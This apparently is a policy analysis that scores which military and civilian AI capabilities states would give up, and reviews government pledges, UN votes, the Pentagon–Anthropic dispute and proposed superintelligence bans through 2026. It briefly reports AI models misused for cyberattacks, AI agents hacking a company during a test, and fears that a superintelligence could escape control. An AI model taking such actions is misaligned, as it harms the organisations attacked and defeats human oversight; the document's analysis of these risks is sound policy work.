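| Weapon, state and year | Military value | Economic value | Control | Rival's advantage | Entanglement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, United States, 1963 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles on the seabed, United States, 1971 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
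| Anti-personnel mines, Finland, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, Soviet Union, 1987 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The low totals for the American renunciations and the high total for the INF Treaty fit the evidence, but this is a weak test because anyone scoring these cases already knows how they ended.

The Finnish case is more useful because the total is misleading. A total of six should mean that mines are easy to give up, yet Finland valued them enough to leave the ban. Low scores on the other criteria hide the high military value. Any capability that scores 3 or 4 for military value should therefore count as hard to give up, whatever its total. Scharre and Lamberth raised this risk in 2022, suggesting that after the Cold War many states may have felt they were giving up mines they were not using anyway, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might change their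 minds.

### Scores for eight AI capabilities

These scores are for a large military power with its own AI industry, such as the United States, in late 2026.

| Capability | Military value | Economic value | Control | Rival's advantage | Entanglement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery of children | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
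| AI help in making biological weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mass surveillance | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| AI target selection under human approval | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Training the most capable general models | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

No government has a use for sexual imagery of children, and nobody can withdraw the images once they circulate. A ban burdens only the developers of general image models, who must stop their models from producing them.

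**AI authority to launch nuclear weapons.** A state might want a machine to launch its missiles if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Submarines that can survive an attack meet most of this need. A machine that mistook a false alarm for an attack could start a nuclear war, so control scores 0. Copying a rival that automated its launches would bring little safety. Entanglement is low because AI could still help analyse radar and satellite data while people decided whether to launch, though its advice might sway them.

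Some governments have already promised to keep people in charge of the decision. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* points out that an adversary could not observe whether a state had kept such a promise. That would be a serious problem for a weapon that states wanted, but it matters much less here.

**AI help in making biological weapons.** A large state that already employs skilled microbiologists would gain little from AI, and the objections Nixon's advisers raised in 1969 still apply. If AI made it possible to design germs with predictable effects, the scores for military value and control would both rise. Entanglement is already high, because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as weapons designers. A model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will also refuse some legitimate ones.

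**Mass surveillance.** AI can transcribe calls, recognise faces and search records that no police force has enough staff to read. There is little evidence that mass surveillance makes democracies safer. In 2014 a US government oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of telephone records and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended that programme the following year. AI may find more in such data than analysts did then, so the score is 2 rather than 1. Entanglement is high because police looking for one suspect use the same cameras and databases.

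**Autonomous weapons aimed at people** can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator, and one soldier can launch many of them. Piloted drones and artillery can do much of the same job, so their military value scores 3 rather than 4. Crootof argued that a commander can stay responsible for an autonomous weapon if it searches a limited area for a short time, as the Israeli Harpy does when hunting radars. She thought this was impossible on long missions in unfamiliar places, so control scores 2.

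Entanglement is high because the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be only software. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that all the component technologies for autonomous weapons already existed by 2015.

**AI target selection under human approval.** Software proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack them. Analysts could do this without AI, but far more slowly. The score for control is higher than for autonomous weapons because a person can reject a mistake, although someone who has only seconds to approve each target may reject very few. Entanglement is 4 because software that recognises a tank in a satellite photograph also serves intelligence analysis, ship tracking and mapping. States would lose much less from a rule that the person must have enough time and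 information than from a ban.

**Offensive cyber operations.** States break into foreign computers to spy, steal and sabotage, often without admitting it, and few other methods offer the same reach at so little risk. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. States cannot fully control these operations. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, including Russia's own oil company Rosneft. Defenders also need AI that finds weaknesses in software, so that they can fix them before attackers find them, which is why this capability gets the maximum score on entanglement.

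**Training the most capable general models.** These models can write software, analyse photographs and plan operations, so a state without them would fall behind in several fields at once. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to prevent China from catching up. The models are also commercially valuable. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion during 2025, according to its finance chief, and Nvidia sold $115 billion worth of chips and other data-centre equipment in the year to January 2025. Sales to AI developers partly reflect what investors expect rather than what customers already pay for, but revenue from customers alone is far more than any other capability on the list earns.

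Control scores only 2 because developers can test a model before release but cannot reliably predict everything it will do. Whether states would want a superintelligence that nobody could control is a separate question.

Entanglement is surprisingly low for such a broad technology. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and that governments can track chips. A limit on the largest training runs could therefore leave smaller and existing models unaffected. The limit would need frequent revision, though, because the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a model that exceeds the limit today would need only a sixteenth as much computing in three years.

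### Evidence from budgets and battlefields

The high scores for the military uses are based partly on what armies are buying. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the logistics to support them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase of any defence programme or office (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026)).

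These sums exaggerate how much the Pentagon wants weapons that choose their own targets. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and staff | 4.3 |

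Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is plainly for AI, and not all of that is for weapons. Much of the rest would buy drones that people fly remotely, and systems that shoot drones down. But a large fleet of piloted drones makes autonomy more attractive, because trained pilots are scarce and new software can make some of the drones autonomous.

These are also requests rather than money spent. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke in October of a one-time investment of about $50 billion, which may overlap with the April request. He expected the Pentagon to handle hundreds of thousands of single-use attack drones in 2026 and millions in later years. An Army programme announced in December 2025 would buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each.

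Congress seems at least as keen. Senators drafted a defence bill that would put a four-star general in charge of robot warfare (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drone technology among the areas that need steady funding increases every year rather than one-time funding.

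Less is known about China's spending. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the military is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 put China's military spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year, but that was a minimum and is now old. Public contracts also omit secret work, so they are better evidence of a broad interest in AI than of how much China spends on any one weapon.

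The contracts also support the high entanglement scores. CSET found that nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership, and that many advertised products for both civilian and military customers, so inspectors checking a ban on targeting software would have to visit ordinary technology companies.

Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Pilots fly most of these drones, so the figure is direct evidence that drones are valuable but only indirect evidence that autonomy is. But both sides have added software that guides a drone through the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts its link to the pilot, which suggests they want autonomy for the task that piloted drones do worst.

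Diplomacy also provides evidence. O'Connell, who favours a ban, writes in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that China, Russia and the United States have united to prevent one. These rivals agree on so little else that they probably all want to keep the weapons, though each may also doubt that the others would obey a ban.

### Which ranks depend on the weights

Equal weights are arbitrary, and different ministries would choose different ones. This table triples the weight of some criteria and leaves the others alone.

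| Capability | Equal weights | Military value and rival's advantage tripled | Control tripled | Entanglement tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery of children | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI nuclear launch authority | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Biological weapons help | 6 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Mass surveillance | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | 12 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 13 | 25 | 17 | 21 |
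| AI target selection | 14 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Training general models | 16 | 32 | 20 | 20 |

The three capabilities with the lowest totals keep their ranks under every weighting tried. The rank of training general models changes most. It falls to third when entanglement counts triple, ties with target selection when control counts triple, and drops below target selection, 12 to 13, when economic value is left out.

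Most of the ranking does not depend on how the criteria are weighted. Target selection scores at least as high as autonomous weapons on every criterion, so no weighting could put autonomous weapons above it. The same reasoning fixes the order of 21 of the 28 possible pairs. The other seven all involve training or surveillance. Even help with biological weapons could rank above training, but only if entanglement counted more than eleven times as much as each of the other criteria.

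The scores are a bigger source of error. If a reasonable person could change any of them by one point, the order of autonomous weapons, hacking and target selection, with totals of 12, 13 and 14, is uncertain. The largest gap in the ranking, between biological weapons help at 6 and surveillance at 10, would remain after most such changes. The four capabilities with the highest totals, all above this gap, also score at least 3 for military value, the level at which Finland's mines proved too useful to give up.

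### Whose scores, and for how long

Other states would produce different rankings. A one-party government that relies on surveillance to stay in power might score the security value of surveillance at 4, which would raise its total to 12, level with autonomous weapons. A poor state without nuclear weapons might score help with biological weapons at 3 for military value and 2 for rival's advantage, which would raise the total from 6 to 9, and the capability would no longer count as easy to give up. A country with no large AI developer would have no training programme to give up, but it would lose the use of future models.

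Officials can also easily misjudge what a rival would lose by assuming it has the same needs as their own state. An American official applying this procedure to the Soviet Union in 1972 would probably have given biological weapons a low score, overlooking the Soviet scientists and generals who wanted them.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems and related equipment roughly quadrupled in one year. Some of that increase may reflect enthusiasm, since Scharre and Lamberth warned that military talk of AI as a "game-changing" technology often goes beyond what armies have bought. But officials decide by what they believe a weapon will do, so enthusiasm can block a ban as effectively as real value can.

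A low total means only that a government would lose little by giving the capability up. The people most likely to want sexual images of children are outside government, as are most of those who would need AI's help to make a virus. States could renounce both uses and lose almost nothing, but they would still have to stop other people from pursuing them.

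## What have governments promised not to do with AI, and what did it cost them?

If the ranking is right, we should expect governments to readily promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and to ban sexual images of children, but to resist limits on autonomous weapons. Their promises and refusals up to December 2026 are a better test of the ranking than anyone's scores.

### Who decides to launch

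On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, as Dawn reported. The two presidents signed no treaty and arranged no way to check compliance.

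The United States had already promised, in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise that year. A US national security memorandum issued the month before the Lima meeting also contained a prohibition of this kind, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out. When a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how imminent the danger was, he said he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). His admission is credible because he was presenting the Lima statement as an achievement and had a reason to exaggerate the danger. The United States almost certainly gave up nothing by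 making the promise.

China's case is harder to judge. Two months before Lima, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, it had declined to endorse a text that included human control over nuclear weapons. When reporters asked Sullivan what had changed, he told them to ask Beijing. The difference in wording may partly explain it. The Seoul text, like the American policy, covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, which would include much of the work of computers that detect missiles and advise commanders. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. According to the Pentagon, China is building the warning systems it would need to fire before incoming missiles land, and AI could help interpret their data in the few minutes available. China probably gave up nothing it wanted in Lima, but its planning papers are secret, so this conclusion is only moderately certain.

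Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep to the statement. In May 2026, before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be on agenda* still treated it as an understanding that the two sides might discuss in more detail. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with easing fears that major powers might automate nuclear launches. A promise can bring that benefit without changing anyone's plans.

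Russia took no part in the Lima statement, but little public evidence suggests that it plans to let a computer order an attack. The Soviet Perimeter system left the last decision to officers. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been testing, would steer itself across an ocean, but only after people had launched it. Russia has given up nothing here, and whether a promise would require it to give up anything is mostly guesswork.

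Official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing have moved slowly. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical advice instead of an arms control deal. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (*China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, The Standard). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would focus on keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Talks about what criminals and terrorists might do with AI do not require either government to restrain itself. That summer Quartz (2026) reported plans for a meeting before Xi's visit to the United States in September,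 with the agenda still open.

### What the nuclear powers voted against

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For, against, abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
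| AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
| Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the nuclear resolution, although four of them had already promised to keep people in charge of the launch decision. The resolution went further and called for human control and oversight of the whole system of command, control and communications. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that the resolution urged nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming this control and oversight. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to these systems, and China's reasoning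 was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

Judging by their objections, these governments want AI to help them detect attacks and plan responses, and will promise only that it won't give the order to launch. The orbital ban was similar, in that the Soviet Union gave up bombs stationed in orbit but kept missiles that travelled only part of an orbit. The votes are weak evidence that any government wants automated launches, because nuclear powers routinely resist General Assembly instructions about their arsenals.

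The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. It said it changed sides because the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution only called for discussion and a three-day meeting, so the new administration was evidently objecting to where such a meeting might lead.

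### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It bans no weapon, though people often describe it as a ban on weapons that fire without human approval. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that choose their own targets need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

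The directive adds some time and paperwork for the Pentagon, but a general can still get an autonomous weapon if the reviewers agree, so it is not a renunciation. This assessment is based on the directive's text, and confidence is high.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in 2023, extended much the same approach to other countries. More than 50 states have endorsed its non-binding advice on testing, training and senior review, but Russia and China have not. The first draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. By design, the declaration called for little change in US practice, because it largely repeated the Pentagon's existing rules. It may have called for slightly more change from some smaller signatories that had no such rules.

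Summits on military AI have produced only non-binding texts, and support for them has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. About as many endorsed the Seoul text in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries raced ahead. If he is right, military AI is a weapon that states want, as in the earlier example, and reassurance alone will not produce a ban.

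The meeting the General Assembly had requested took place in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measure. Participants had discussed ideas ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge. Between February and April, American forces had used an AI system called Maven to help find targets in Iran, so a ban would have taken away a tool they had just relied on in a war.

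### Five days in Geneva

The most serious attempt at binding rules has gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also includes the blinding laser protocol. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States could no longer use the lack of an agreed definition as an excuse for delay, although campaigners thought the accompanying report was weak.

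Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority at first backed talks on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

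Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings is partly second-hand. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the outcome and reports that campaigners mostly blamed Russia. Løvold's details of the last night are also about Russia, although his headline accuses the United States too. The United States had less need to object openly while Russia was doing so, but its vote in 2025, its absence in June and its spending on drones and autonomy all support the accusation.

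Russia has long argued that existing international law is enough. China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban, but only on lethal machines that act without any human control from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn to do more than their makers expected. No general would want such a weapon, so a treaty on these terms would not require China to give up any weapon it wants. It would also leave out the drones that armies are developing.

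By December 2026, no major military power had accepted a binding limit on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia very likely refused because they want the freedom to build them. It is less certain that they refused for the sake of any particular weapon, because both governments rejected talks before anyone had drafted a ban whose effects they could assess.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. The states most likely to sign would be those that would give up the least by doing so.

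### An offer to check the ban on germ weapons

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was a surprise because the United States had rejected inspections under the treaty in 2001.

Trump gave few details, and what the United States would have to give up depends on them. A system that searched scientific papers, trade records and satellite photographs would reveal little that a rival could not already find. One that read laboratory records might catch more cheating, but it would revive the worry about military and commercial secrets that helped to defeat the inspections plan. The offer gives up no weapon, because Washington renounced biological weapons in 1969. The United States has probably given up nothing so far, and the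 less intrusive system seems likelier, though that is only a guess.

### What the European Union banned

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest set of AI prohibitions that any group of governments has accepted. Its first bans took effect in February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for making sexual images of children. The issue had become urgent that January, after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, produced large numbers of such images of women and some of children.

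The ban burdens app makers and developers of general image models, who need safeguards to comply. Governments gave up nothing, because no ministry used such software. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties would have cost companies far more than the ban does.

Several of the older bans covered things that governments did want, and there they kept exceptions:

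| Banned practice | What remains legal |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for missing people and victims, preventing a terrorist attack, finding suspects in serious crimes |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Helping a human assessment that rests on facts about an actual crime |
| Reading emotions at work and in schools | Medical and safety uses |
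| Sorting people by race, religion or politics from biometric data | Some police work on lawfully acquired images |

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public. The member states' governments wanted exceptions for the police and got them that December. Ministers bargained for months over these exceptions, which is good evidence that they valued the technology. The final rule still restricts the police, who need prior authorisation and can use the technology only for listed purposes. This is one of the few cases in this section where governments accepted a limit on a tool they wanted.

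The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had limited power to do otherwise, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The governments were content with the exemption, and none has offered to apply the Act's bans to its own army or intelligence services.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

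In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because agencies may buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

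The department's spokesman replied that it had no interest in either use, but the department insisted on the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Hegseth gave Anthropic until the late afternoon of 27 February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Later that day Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

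The department may have wanted the uses after all, or at least expected to want them. It may instead have objected to a private company setting any limits on what the armed forces could do. Officials made that objection in public, and it is a serious one, because a supplier doesn't answer to voters as a president does.

The agreement OpenAI announced that same night helps to separate them. According to the text OpenAI published, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This sounds similar to Anthropic's limit but is weaker, because Directive 3000.09 asks for appropriate human judgment, which need not mean human control over each attack, and the department can rewrite its own directive. The department therefore rejected Anthropic's limit, which it could not have lifted on its own, and accepted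 one from OpenAI that it could.

The penalties are also evidence that the department valued its freedom to choose, because imposing them meant giving up a supplier whose models it was already using on classified networks. Anger may partly explain their severity. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

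The department probably cared more about who set the limits than about either use. It is unclear how much it wants fully autonomous weapons. Its spokesman's denial is weak evidence, because a department that wanted them would also have had reason to deny it. The Joint Chiefs took a similar position in 1969, when they opposed a promise never to put missiles on the seabed even though they had no plans to do so.

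## Would states give up superintelligent AI as they gave up weapons they could not control?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over AI that people can still direct, but campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) fear that nobody could direct it. One argument for a ban draws on biological weapons, which Nixon's advisers rejected partly because they could not predict how germs would spread. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than a stray germ, because it could overpower the state that built it. On this view, a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would not want one, so it would give up nothing by accepting a ban.

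The argument depends on how likely a loss of control is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Most governments have not accepted anything close to this view.

### What made uncontrollable weapons easy to give up

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 more because it had nuclear weapons than because germs were unpredictable, so its decision supports the argument less than it seems to. The Soviet Union kept making germ weapons that were just as unpredictable. Leaders seem to give up a weapon they cannot control easily only if they believe the danger is real, have a substitute and would lose little civilian profit.

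Leaders' beliefs matter even when they are wrong. Nixon's advisers may have exaggerated how unpredictable germs were, but he acted on what they told him. Everyone knew what an epidemic was, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so leaders have to judge the danger from forecasts and smaller accidents. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI. In September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Neither Finland nor Norway has a leading AI developer, so the declaration required little of them.

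Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. These tools are a plausible substitute for superintelligence in civilian use, because a ban could leave today's models available, but a poor one against a rival that has a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons, the substitute in 1969, might deter a government that owned a superintelligence, but they would help little against a machine that no government controlled.

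The biggest difference between AI and the banned weapons is civilian profit. No company depended on germ weapons for its income. AI developers sell the same general models they are trying to make far more capable, and they use those models in that work. Anthropic said its Claude model wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

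### When should a state hold back?

Suppose that a superintelligence under control is worth 10 to a state, that losing control costs it 100, and that going without is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of losing control, building is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This is negative when *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A state acting alone should then abstain out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

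A substitute lowers the threshold, and civilian profit raises it. If ordinary AI already provides 6 of the 10, abstaining is worth 6, and the state should hold back once *p* is above 3.6 percent. If profits raise the value of success to 50 and there is no substitute, the threshold rises to 33 percent. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore make opposite choices.

Now suppose A has a rival, state B, that will build superintelligence whether or not A does. B has the same chance *p* of losing control, and an escaped superintelligence harms A as much as it harms B. If A does not build and B keeps control, A falls behind and loses 20. If both build and neither loses control, their advantages cancel and A gets 0. Suppose also that A's project raises the total chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, because the two projects use similar methods and would tend to fail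 in the same way.

If *p* is 20 percent, A's expected payoff is −36 from abstaining and −25 from building. Abstaining lowers the chance of disaster from 25 to 20 percent, which raises A's expected payoff by 5, but the risk of falling behind reduces it by 16. With these numbers, A should abstain only if *p* is above 75 percent, compared with 9 percent when it had no rival.

The conclusion depends heavily on those 5 points. If the two projects failed independently, A's entry would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 36 percent, and A would do equally badly whether or not it entered. A government that thinks its own project adds a lot of danger has a reason to stop even if its rival continues.

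When B's choice is uncertain, A has to weigh the chance that B is building:

| Chance of losing control | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build | A should hold back if the chance that B builds is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −24 | −10 | Never |
| 10% | −1 | −28 | −15 | 7% |
| 20% | −12 | −36 | −25 | 52% |
| 30% | −23 | −44 | −35 | 72% |

The figures are A's payoffs, and A gets 0 if neither builds. At 5 percent, superintelligence is a coveted weapon, and from 10 percent upwards it is an assurance problem. Verification matters most when leaders are only moderately worried. At 10 percent, A must be about 93 percent sure that B is holding back before it does the same, whereas at 30 percent it can accept a good deal of doubt.

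### Proposals for a ban

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of the political figures listed had already left office.

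In a poll released with the statement, 64 percent of respondents wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, according to the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). The campaigners published these figures themselves, and people may answer differently when a pause requires them to give something up.

Others have drafted treaties. One early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have limited the computing power that developers could use. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors say they are not policymakers and know little about international law, and they offer the draft as an illustration.

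The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft of more than fifty pages. The United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with extensive verification because the parties do not trust each other. The research restrictions would be harder to check, because governments can track the chips that large training runs need, but a few people can work out a better training method in an ordinary office.

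Some legislators want to act without waiting for a treaty. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain would give up more than most countries under such a ban, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

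Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban in the United States, along with a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI published the British letter, argued that governments should not wait for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). No government with a leading AI industry has adopted any of these proposals.

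### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the UN in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Later that week he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could still keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

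The name of the dialogue is misleading, because the White House said the two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their word for AI in general. Talks under that name may have nothing to do with machines that surpass people. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

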